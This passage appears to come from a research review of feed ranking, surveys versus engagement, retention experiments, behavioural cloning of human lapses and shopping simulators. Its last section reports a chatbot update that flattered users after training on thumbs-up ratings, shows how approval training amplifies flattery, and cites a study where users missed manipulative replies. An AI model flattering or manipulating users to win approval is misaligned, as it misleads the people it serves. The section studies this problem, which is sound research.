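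Four participants produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so deliberately, because they reasoned that a company wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust. A feed based on stated preferences can therefore fail if people can't recognise what they are asking for.

Asking for a full set of preferences at the start also assumes that people know them and will keep them up to date. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried asking during use instead, with *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest avoiding such clips. It asks the user when it cannot tell whether a video fits a preference, and it periodically summarises what they have been watching.

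Compass changes the feed by hiding unwanted videos and inserting wanted ones. It also searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. YouTube's log then contains views and likes that Compass generated, though they match what the user said they wanted.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full version, and the other seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or ask for the feed to be adjusted again.

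| | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One person in the second group forgot that the controls existed. The difference in how much the groups changed their preferences is good evidence that people use controls more when the controls appear in the feed. The other two results partly follow from Compass's design, since it inserted matching videos itself. Compass users felt more in control but did not rate their time as significantly better spent.

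Users' stated preferences were mostly about topics, such as history or restaurants in New York, and seldom about how long or how compulsively they watched. Barua and colleagues suggest that prompts inside a feed direct people's attention to whatever is on the screen. Someone could therefore get a feed full of history videos and still watch for forty minutes longer than they meant to.

### Could the surveys be misleading?

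Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, make up an opinion because someone asked, or change their behaviour after being asked. Any of these could produce a gap between surveys and clicks even if the clicks accurately reflected what people want.

None of them explains why the engagement feed contained more anger and hostility. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same posts without being given anyone's preferences, and its labels showed a similar pattern. People's statements about what they wanted to see are more open to doubt.

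If everyone exaggerated their interest in every post equally, the comparison between feeds would not change, because the same people rated both. The comparison would be biased if people understated their interest in angry posts in particular. Political posts in the engagement feed scored about 0.3 points higher for anger and 0.065 points lower for being wanted. If people lowered their "wanted" ratings by about 0.2 points for each extra point of anger, just to appear reasonable, that alone would account for the difference.

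Two results suggest that people weren't simply trying to look good. In Milli and colleagues' study, they kept asking for posts hostile to their opponents. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, they admitted enjoying the "ideal" article less. Neither result settles the matter, since people's friends may approve of hostility towards opponents, and asking what people "ideally" want encourages high-minded answers. It seems reasonable to accept that what people want differs from what they engage with, but not to rely on the exact size of the difference.

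People's answers about their values have some support from their behaviour, since they matched the accounts people chose to follow and the posts they liked and reposted. But if someone exaggerates how much they value caring, a feed that demotes posts about caring will look more misaligned than it is. The young adults' feeds are harder to interpret. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia used fictional people to reduce the pressure to look good, but participants then decided what someone else should see, which may be quite different from what they want for themselves.

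Opinions made up on the spot are less of a problem for comparisons between feeds, because careless or arbitrary answers to twenty posts in a row would usually make the feeds look more alike. Such opinions matter a great deal for an individual user, because a platform might treat a passing thought as a lasting wish. Barua and colleagues accept that people form preferences by reflecting on them, which is why Compass repeatedly asks users about their preferences.

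Asking people about their behaviour also changes it, but probably not by much. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for socially desirable behaviour. A later review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of 0.14 among students and 0.05 among other people.

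Milli and colleagues avoided most of this problem by collecting the posts before asking about them. However, 447 participants took part more than once, so earlier questions could have influenced what they did on Twitter between surveys. Compass is partly meant to change behaviour. If its users watch more history videos, the cause may be the better selection, the reminder that they wanted history, or both.

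### An angry reply can be intended

People may deliberately engage with posts they don't want to see, so even a completely honest survey would not show that their engagement was a lapse. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research by Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz, who found that people often engage more with political content they disagree with. They call this the "confrontation effect" and attribute it to a strong drive to voice outrage. Someone who corrected a false claim about their town, for example, may have fully intended to reply even if they would rather not have seen the post.

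The table shows three people who might write the same reply to the same post.

| The person who replies | Glad they replied? | Wants more such posts? | Lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a claim they think is harmful | yes | no | no |
| Enjoys looking for opponents to argue with | yes | yes | no |
| Had resolved to stop arguing with strangers | no | no | yes |

A log would record the same event for all three, and a feed that rewards replies would show each of them more posts like the one they answered. Only the second person would be happy with that. Discounting the reply as a mistake would be right for the third person but wrong for the first, who replied deliberately. The error in the first person's case is treating a wish to answer a post as a wish to see more like it. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers on the X study, says in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify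 outrage* that people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry.

People's clicks can also differ from their stated interests without lapses or anger. Someone who selected "science" may open an article about an election just to find out who won. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the topics people had selected in a news app with the articles they opened over six months, using 17,512 clicks. When the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, the list contained the clicked article only 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a baseline drawn from other recommendations that day. Many people reached articles through headlines, notifications or search.

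None of these studies asked people whether they regretted individual replies or clicks, so they can't show how much of the gap consists of lapses. They can also miss lapses entirely, since a person can want every post in a session and still regret how long it lasted. To find both kinds of problem, an audit would have to ask whether people want more posts like the one they replied to, whether they are glad they replied, and, at the end of the session, whether they meant to stay so long.

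## Platform experiments with surveys and return visits

A platform can survey thousands of people every day, change its feed in response, and see whether they come back, while an outside audit can ask only a few hundred people about a few posts each. Several large platforms were doing this by early 2024 but had published little about it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, compiled the public evidence after a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts. One said its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation.

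Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, meaning more users came back. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Since then, staff at Meta, TikTok, Kuaishou and Google have published results from live tests.

### From a few answers to every post

Kuaishou gets few survey answers, so it has to predict satisfaction for the views without one. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that people click on fewer than 2% of these questions. That leaves an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. People in the KuaiRand dataset received nearly 12,000 recommendations a month, so at this rate each would give about one answer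 a month.

A platform that surveys its users first has to choose which views to ask about. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it learns nothing about videos that people skip immediately. Surveying a random sample of all recommendations avoids this gap.

The next step is to correct for who responds. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 casual ones. Of the heavy users, 10% answer, and 80% of those say they liked the video. Of the casual users, 2% answer, and 40% of those say they liked it. The platform receives 120 answers, and 88 of them (73%) are favourable. If it divides each answer by that person's chance of responding, the 80 favourable answers from heavy users count as 800 and the 8 from casual users as 400. The corrected figure is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

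Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, corrected for survey nonresponse at TikTok using weights from a second model that predicts who will submit a survey. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, the correction raised the AUC for predicting dissatisfaction from 0.71 to 0.855 (0.5 is guessing). The AUC for predicting whether people would call a video inappropriate rose only from 0.672 to 0.697. These tests could include only the people in that quarter who did respond. If someone ignores a survey because they are too absorbed to stop scrolling, and nothing else in their data distinguishes them, the weights can't correct for their missing answer.

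The platform then trains a model to predict the answer for any person and post. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that takes the main ranking system's predictions as inputs and estimates whether a person would say that a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified a video as a match, people agreed 48.3% of the time. With the new model, they agreed 63.2% of the time. The new model also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%.

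Finally, the platform adds the prediction to the ranking score and runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or new ranking and compares the results. In Meta's test, which covered more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The changes in ratings show that the system does what Meta trained it to do, but not that matching users' interests is the right goal. Someone who regrets spending forty minutes on a feed could still truthfully say that most of the videos matched their interests.

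Li and colleagues checked their survey against behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. That shows that people weren't answering at random. But agreement with behaviour is an odd standard for a survey meant to correct behavioural data, since the most useful answers are the ones that differ from that data.

### Asking people whether they will return

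In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of question at Meta. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries, including people who had skipped the video, and asked each question separately.

| Name | What users rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts | 63,708 |
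| Interest Matching | How well the video matched their interests | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | How far the video was worth their time | 76,263 |

The researchers averaged each user's answers for each type of content and compared the averages. Retentive Relevance had a correlation of 0.63 with Worth Your Time and 0.58 with Interest Matching, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. It correlated more strongly with Worth Your Time for practical or motivational videos (0.69, against 0.55 for Interest Matching). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was stronger with Interest Matching (0.65, against 0.51 for Worth Your Time).

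Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would return the next day, counting people as returning only if they watched more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used data on each user's past 28 days, their activity that day, their reactions to the video, the video's topic, and details such as age group. The table shows the results of adding one survey answer to the model.

| Data | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
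|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only Retentive Relevance produced a statistically significant improvement. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

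This is a striking result for one question about one video, but the question has an advantage because an honest answer predicts whether the person will return, which is what the test measured. Someone who habitually opens the app but wishes they didn't can truthfully answer "very likely". Someone who loved the video but has decided to delete the app tonight might answer "very unlikely", and the platform would count that against the video.

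The Worth Your Time result points the same way. People's direct judgements of a video's value did not improve predictions of whether they would return. Retentive Relevance did improve them, although one video among hundreds may be just as weak a guide to future visits there. The most likely explanation is that people know their own routines. A platform could distinguish what people expect to do from what they want to do by also asking, "Would you like to come back for more posts like this?" It should be careful about counting a visit as a success when the person expected to return but would rather not.

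Nearly every view in a live feed lacks a survey answer, so Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that a person would say "likely" or "very likely", mostly from behaviour and information about the video. They had found that answers shared little information with any single engagement signal. This made the survey worth running, but it also makes the answers hard to predict. The gain of five percentage points in accuracy came from real answers, and predicted answers presumably carry less information.

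The ranking formula uses only the more confident predictions:

$$\text{final score} = \text{base score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le \hat p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \end{cases}$$

A video with $\hat p$ = 0.8 gains α, one with 0.5 is unchanged, and one with 0.18 loses 0.2β. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the promoted videos would deserve promotion, and the lower one so that about 60% of the demoted videos would deserve demotion.

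They tested this ranking for 14 days against the existing one.

| Measure | Change (%) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skips | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The improvement in retention is tiny. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, 0.03% is about one extra session a year, and the range of error nearly includes zero. Sessions per user is also a poor measure of deliberate return, since it counts idle checks of the app. The fall in complaints is much larger and better established. The control group had the ordinary ranking, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained on Worth Your Time would have done as well. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

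### Buttons for seeing less

Complaints can also be an input to the ranking. Before the recent survey models, Milli, Belli and Hardt used one type of complaint to work out what Twitter users valued (*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, 2020). Twitter sent notifications about posts, and users could press "See less often" on any they didn't want. The researchers assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value, and used the presses to interpret everything else users did.

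As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 4% of unwanted notifications and never on the others. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they clicked, a quarter of those notifications must have been unwanted. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they lingered over, 5% of those were unwanted. Even a rarely used button can therefore help measure how reliably clicking or lingering indicates that people value a notification.

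In practice the 4% isn't constant, because people often click on a notification to find out whether they want it and only then press the button. When the model left this out, a click lowered the estimated probability that the person valued the notification from an assumed 50% to 32%. When the model included it, a click raised the probability to 65%. Watching a video raised it to 77%, replying to 93%, and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%.

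The last two figures show the limits of the method. People reply to posts they would rather not have seen, and they linger over tempting ones. Someone in the middle of a lapse is unlikely to press "See less often", so the model will tend to score the lapse as valuable. Milli, Belli and Hardt mention videos that people watch out of temptation as one reason to distrust engagement, but their button can identify such a video only if people object to that particular video. They declined to report any effect on engagement because they reasoned that a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. They suggested comparing the measure with survey answers instead.

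Facebook made that comparison for a similar signal, according to internal documents in the review by Cunningham and colleagues. It trained a model on negative feedback, such as pressing a small X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The number of people who called posts worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. But people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts, though one had increased use as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find.

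At TikTok, Yu and colleagues used surveys to make up for the shortage of complaints. They asked users whether a video was suitable for the platform and, if not, why, then lowered the ranking of videos likely to get bad answers. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%. They measured retention for one improvement to the model. As at Meta, complaints fell while retention barely changed: dislikes dropped by 0.81% and long-term retention rose by 0.01%.

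A button also helps only if the platform keeps acting on it. An audit by the non-profit Mozilla found that YouTube's dislike button had very little effect on later recommendations, Fortune (2022) reported. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested what happens on TikTok when someone goes back to watching a topic they had refused. Automated accounts refused videos on a topic for 200 recommendations, then started watching them again. Compared with identical accounts that kept refusing, they received significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs if they had refused by skipping, and in 5 of 15 if they had used "Not Interested". This is the right response for a person whose tastes have changed back, but for someone trying to stay away from sports betting, one evening's lapse could undo a considered instruction.

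### Looking for preference behind several behaviours

In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) treat every behaviour on YouTube Shorts as a noisy measurement of hidden factors, rather than choosing one signal to trust. One part of their model predicts behaviour from the video's length, the session so far and the user's general tendencies. A second part explains the rest with three hidden factors: how much the person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative.

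If someone finishes nearly every short video, we learn little about a video from the fact that they finished it. We learn more from a like by someone who rarely likes anything. The ranking uses the first and third factors but not the second, because an active response could be a complaint.

The model predicted likes and dislikes better than YouTube's existing one, and in a 14-day test it raised what Chang and colleagues call the "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. They don't explain how YouTube calculates this metric, so the figure is hard to interpret. The method should help with long videos that collect watch time merely by being long, but it is less clear that it helps with lapses. The person in the first example watched the dog on the skateboard twice and liked it, so that video would score well on both factors, whatever they thought of the evening as a whole.

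### The dispute over retention

Platform companies value return visits more than almost anything else. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham observes that company leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in long-term retention. Whether this priority is good for users depends on why they come back.

Opening an app the next day is usually a more deliberate choice than letting the next video play. Agarwal and colleagues tried to infer utility from return times for the same reason. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the review, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that there is a "pretty good argument" that people who return to an app for months or years are getting something out of it.

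Two long tests in the review support him. Facebook removed most of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ran the opposite test, demoting "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but then recovered and exceeded a comparison group's within three months. Disappointing content can evidently hold people's attention while making them less likely to return, and a company will detect this if it measures retention for long enough.

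However, people also return out of habit, as Allcott and colleagues' experiment showed, or because they have no alternative. A person may open an app they dislike because their running club posts its schedule nowhere else.

Engagement ranking itself raises retention. Platforms at the workshop reported that users with mostly chronological feeds came back substantially less, and that in some cases the drop lasted for years. But in the Twitter audit, people barely preferred the engagement feed's posts. Either people get something from the ranked feed that questions about single posts don't measure, or they don't want much of the extra use. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta and also co-wrote the review, distinguishes in the same interview between what people want and what they "want to want".

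A fall in use can also be good for users. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment gave up money to keep time limits that a company would have scrapped if it judged features by use.

Retention is therefore a reasonable check for clickbait and other content that people come to resent, if the test runs for many months. It is a poor check for compulsion. A small rise over two weeks is especially weak evidence of value, because a strengthening habit would also produce it.

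The published results also come mostly from the companies themselves, which choose what to test, how to measure it and whether to publish. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users whose revenue depends heavily on maximising use of the app. A company in that position has little reason to launch a signal that makes people happier but leads them to visit less often. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that user experience and platform growth are naturally aligned, but they may have found this partly because signals for which the two conflict rarely reach publication. The leaked Facebook documents are valuable because the company didn't select them for release.

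### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose a new ranking raises visits from 10 to 11 a day. To find out why, researchers could randomly assign people to the old or new feed for several months, then pay a random half of each group to stay off the app for six weeks. Near the end of the break, these people would choose their access for the next month: the full app, the app with a daily limit, a version with only messages and friends' posts, or nothing. The researchers would enforce the choice for a random subset, so that choosing had consequences, and give the others full access to see how often they returned.

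| Why the new feed gets more visits | Extra visits after the break | What people choose during the break |
|---|---|---|
| They value it | continue | the full app |
| Habit | mostly disappear at first | about the same as people from the old feed |
| Temptation | continue | a limit, or nothing |
| They can't reach friends elsewhere | continue | messages and friends' posts |

The break weakens habits but not temptation, so the experiment also needs a choice made in advance. The experiment would still have flaws. People who agree to give up an app for six weeks may be unusually keen to cut down, and six weeks may be too short for an old habit to fade. People whose friends drift away during the break will also have less reason to return.

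Outside researchers could run some of this without a platform's help by paying people to use an app less and rearranging feeds with browser extensions such as Compass. But about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, and browser extensions don't work inside its app. For most short-video viewing, the company would have to agree to change the ranking and then let researchers pay its users to stay off the app.

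## Models trained to imitate recorded behaviour

A recommender that learns from people's lapses offers them more temptation, which they can still refuse, but a model trained by behavioural cloning takes the action itself. An office agent trained on recordings like Meta's might open a news site halfway through a spreadsheet because the employees in the recordings often did.

How often a clone repeats a lapse depends partly on how its developer turns probabilities into actions. Suppose that people in one situation lapse 70% of the time, and a perfectly trained clone gives the lapse a probability of 0.7. If it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it lapses 70% of the time, as people do. If it always takes the likeliest action, it lapses every time. Many systems use a setting between the two, called the temperature *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and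 rescales the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 0.5, the clone lapses 84% of the time:

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = 0.84$$

| How often people lapse | Clone picks at random | *T* = 0.5 | Clone takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |

A clone that always takes the likeliest action therefore avoids people's rare slips but makes their common ones every time. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 41.9% of people accepted the identity-theft service when shown aggressive screens. Such a clone would always decline, but only because slightly more than half of the people did.

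The result also depends on the clone's inputs. Suppose people lapse 90% of the time at night and 20% of the time in the afternoon, and three quarters of the records come from the night. A clone without access to the time learns an overall rate of 72.5%. If it always takes the most likely action, it will lapse every time, even in the afternoon, when people lapse only 20% of the time.

In a long task, small slips add up. A clone with a 2% chance of a slip at each of 50 steps finishes without one only 36% of the time. A person who opens the wrong menu closes it again, but a clone may fail to because, as *Physical AI* points out, its training covers the situations in the recordings and not the ones its own errors lead to.

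### When mistakes are worth copying

A shop might use a simulated customer to test a new checkout page. If real customers often tick the wrong box, the simulated one should too, or the shop won't discover the problem. But an assistant that buys things for someone should tick the right box. A model trained to imitate customers' recorded behaviour could therefore be a good simulated customer and a bad shopping assistant.

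Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*. Their simulator, RecVerse, works from screenshots and is meant to reproduce how people explore, hesitate and compare. Developers of a task-completing agent would treat repeated comparison as a failure, but a simulator has to copy it.

Real shoppers scroll too far by accident and immediately scroll back. Tang and colleagues argue that fitting such actions one by one confuses a model about what the shopper wants, so after an initial stage of cloning, they train RecVerse on whole sessions. It earns more reward if it clicks, adds to the basket and buys about as often as the real shopper did, and if it chooses from similar product categories. This seems sensible for testing recommendations, but anyone testing a page's layout would want the model to reproduce accidental scrolling.

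### Do motives improve prediction?

If lapses make behaviour hard to interpret, information about people's motives might help a model predict it. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping dataset that can be used to test this. For four weeks, a browser plug-in recorded what 51 participants did on Amazon and what was on the page, capturing 28,904 actions across 692 sessions. Occasional pop-ups asked participants to explain what they had just done, which produced 604 stated reasons. Participants also completed surveys about their personality and shopping habits, and some gave interviews.

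For the prediction tests, the researchers cut the data to 5,856 actions and 207 reasons. Most of what they removed was scrolling, but they also dropped sessions with fewer than five actions and some actions that did not "reflect meaningful intent". Someone who opened Amazon out of habit and left after three clicks would be missing from the data. The plug-in did not record checkout details, so a click on "proceed to checkout" counted as a purchase even if the shopper then decided not to buy.

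Wang and colleagues asked four language models, without further training, to predict the next action in 902 cases. The table shows how often each model got it exactly right.

| Model | Profile and stated reasons | Stated reasons only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

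Adding a profile from the surveys and interviews never improved accuracy. Adding stated reasons changed accuracy only slightly, raising it for two models and lowering it for the other two. The reasons affected some other measures more, such as GPT-4.1's predictions of whether a session would end in a purchase. But only about one action in 28 came with a reason, so the experiment can't show how much a fuller record of motives would help.

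*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset but infers motives from behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to other people, and the "inverse" version works backwards from their actions. For each action, a language model lists the options on the page and proposes beliefs that would explain the shopper's choice. It then turns the most distinctive beliefs into seven competing profiles of the shopper. The researchers use the best-scoring profile to predict the next action.

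| Model making the prediction | No profile | Survey and interview profile | Inferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.1% | 17.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 11.8% |

So inferred motives improved prediction, while stated ones did not. Chen and colleagues warn that the format may explain part of the gain, because the inferred profiles describe particular shopping episodes while the others list general traits. Another, simpler explanation may be that the profiles contain clues from the sessions they helped to predict. The researchers describe setting some sessions aside when they tested predictions of product categories, but not for this test. In the category test, the method ranked the categories better than the best alternative but only tied with it on one measure of accuracy.

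As with inverse reinforcement learning, better prediction does not show that the inferred motives are right. The method assumes that the shopper's beliefs explain each action. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper picks a "Cashmere Vanilla" product from eight variants, and the model infers that they value "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". A shopper who tapped that variant by mistake could get the same description.

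Larger datasets can have this problem too. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) uses 31,865 Amazon sessions, 86% of which ended without a purchase. A language model later wrote the reasons for the shoppers' actions. If the model gave a sensible reason for an accidental click, a simulator trained on its explanations would learn a motive the shopper didn't have.

None of these shopping studies directly measured whether models copy people's lapses. To do that, researchers would need to identify which recorded actions people had not intended, train a model on the recordings, and count how often it repeated those actions in new sessions. Chess and programming might be easier to study first, because a chess engine or a software test can identify many mistakes without anyone having to ask the person who made them. But most of those mistakes are miscalculations, so the results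 might not apply to someone who keeps watching videos despite knowing they should stop.

### Simulated customers who won't leave

Models that have not learned from human recordings can make the opposite error and leave out real human behaviour. In the OPeRA test, shoppers ended their session in 40 of 902 cases. GPT-4.1 predicted this 29 times, DeepSeek-R1 five times and the other two models never.

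*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real exchange so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model classified the real and simulated messages.

The simulated messages closely matched those of people who eventually paid. Among people who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made its messages more realistic on average, but made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen suspects that models can't convincingly play someone who drifts away because companies train them to be helpful, engaged conversation partners. After a sales pitch,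 simulated customers were still weighing up the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45% of the time, so a pushy pitch tested on simulated customers would look more effective than it was.

In an example from *MIMESIS* (2026), a customer who wants to replace a desk lamp questions a request for personal details, then provides them and carries on. Assistant models left out this kind of hesitation. Simulators given a description of how people behave can reproduce some of it, but they can also exaggerate it.

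### Keeping lapses out of an agent

Developers who want a model to act for people could *filter or weight the recordings by their outcome*. They choose an outcome, such as whether the person was glad the next morning, and give each recorded action a weight *w* that depends on it. Training then looks for

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

In the earlier example of 100 evenings, the person stayed to watch videos on 70 and left on 30. Suppose that 60 of the 70 stays were lapses. If the developer identifies all 60 and gives each a weight of 0.1, the stays have a total weight of 10 + 6 = 16. The clone's probability of staying falls from 70% to 16/46, or 35%, so a clone that always takes the most likely action now leaves. If the developer identifies only half of the lapses, the stays have a total weight of 43 and the probability of staying is 43/73, or 59%, so that clone still stays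 every time.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. RecVerse's training gives purchases more weight than clicks, which is reasonable for most shopping but would also give more weight to accidental Prime memberships. For Prime, a better outcome would be whether customers used the membership, as in the Amazon settlement.

Deleting bad sessions can also remove useful examples, such as a recording of someone opening the wrong menu and closing it again, which can teach a model to recover. And if everyone gives in to a temptation, no good example remains to copy. Developers can then turn to interactive imitation, in which, according to *Physical AI*, an expert supplies the right action in situations that the trained model gets into. Neither RecVerse nor OPeRA tested whether weighting or cleaning the data removes unintended actions, so there is little direct evidence that either works.

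Developers could instead *condition the model on a stated goal*. At the start of a session, they would ask people what they want, include the answer in the training data, and ask again when the model is in use. This may not solve the problem, because the model learns what people with that goal do, including their lapses. Suppose that on 90 of the same 100 evenings the person came only for the message, and that they stayed on 60 of those and left on 30. A clone that knows they came for the message would still stay 67% of the time (60/90). To avoid copying the lapses, the developer also has to record whether each session achieved its goal, train on that label, and ask the model for a successful session. Only the 30 evenings on which the person left would then count as examples to follow.

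Shopping simulators don't always follow the goals they are given. *CustomerSim* (2026) reports that simulated customers often accept products that violate their explicit preferences or "dealbreakers". A version with further training consistently rejected such products and ended the conversation when nothing suitable was available. This evidence comes from example conversations. It shows that training can make a model stick to a goal, but not that the goal is what a real person wants, because the customers' preferences were part of an assigned role.

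A more cautious approach is to *treat single actions as weak evidence until something confirms them*. *ClawRec* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a recommender for personal agents that can see a user's activity on several websites. It turns each search or visit into an event with a topic, a likely purpose and a level of confidence, and links the event to a current task, such as planning a trip. It stores a lasting preference only after repeated evidence or an explicit statement. Without new evidence, a task moves from "active" to "cooling" and then to "expired", when the system stops using it. Repeated negative feedback can suppress a task sooner. Each entry links to its supporting evidence, and users can read and correct a summary.

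In tests on simulated users, ClawRec put at least one relevant item in its top 20 recommendations 69.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative. An item counted as relevant if it supported the user's next recorded action, so the test could not show whether users would have welcomed the recommendations.

Waiting for confirmation works well against accidents. If a system required the same action on three evenings in a row, a slip with a 5% chance each evening would pass in about one of every 8,000 three-evening periods, while a lapse that happens on 70% of evenings would pass in 34% of them. Wu and colleagues also treat return visits and long viewing as stronger evidence, but temptation produces both. For habitual lapses, the editable summary is probably more useful than waiting.

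### Approval now and judgement later

The remaining remedy is to ask people to judge choices in hindsight. This could be especially useful for chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's immediate approval.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

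A thumbs-up is an entry in a behavioural log, but training on approval can amplify a tendency that cloning would only copy. A common method rewards approval and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of a flattering reply over a candid one are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{candid})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{flattering})}{\pi_0(\text{candid})} \times e^{(r_{\text{flattering}} - r_{\text{candid}})/\beta}$$

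where π₀ is the original model, *r* is the approval rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives both replies equally often, and people approve of 60% of flattering replies and 50% of candid ones. With β = 0.05, the trained model flatters 88% of the time. With β = 0.02, it flatters more than 99% of the time, although the difference in approval is only ten percentage points.

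Users can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. People readily spotted obvious problems, such as invasions of privacy, but often missed flattery or considered it normal. Some recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may simply want comfort, but an approval rating alone doesn't show whether they would still want that reply the next day.

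In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their browser extension, BITE, which prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens if the topic is one that often leads to action, such as travel or shopping. It then checks for a related email, such as a hotel booking. When one arrives, BITE shows the conversation again, prompts the person for new ratings, and invites them to share their browsing history from the time in between.

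Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

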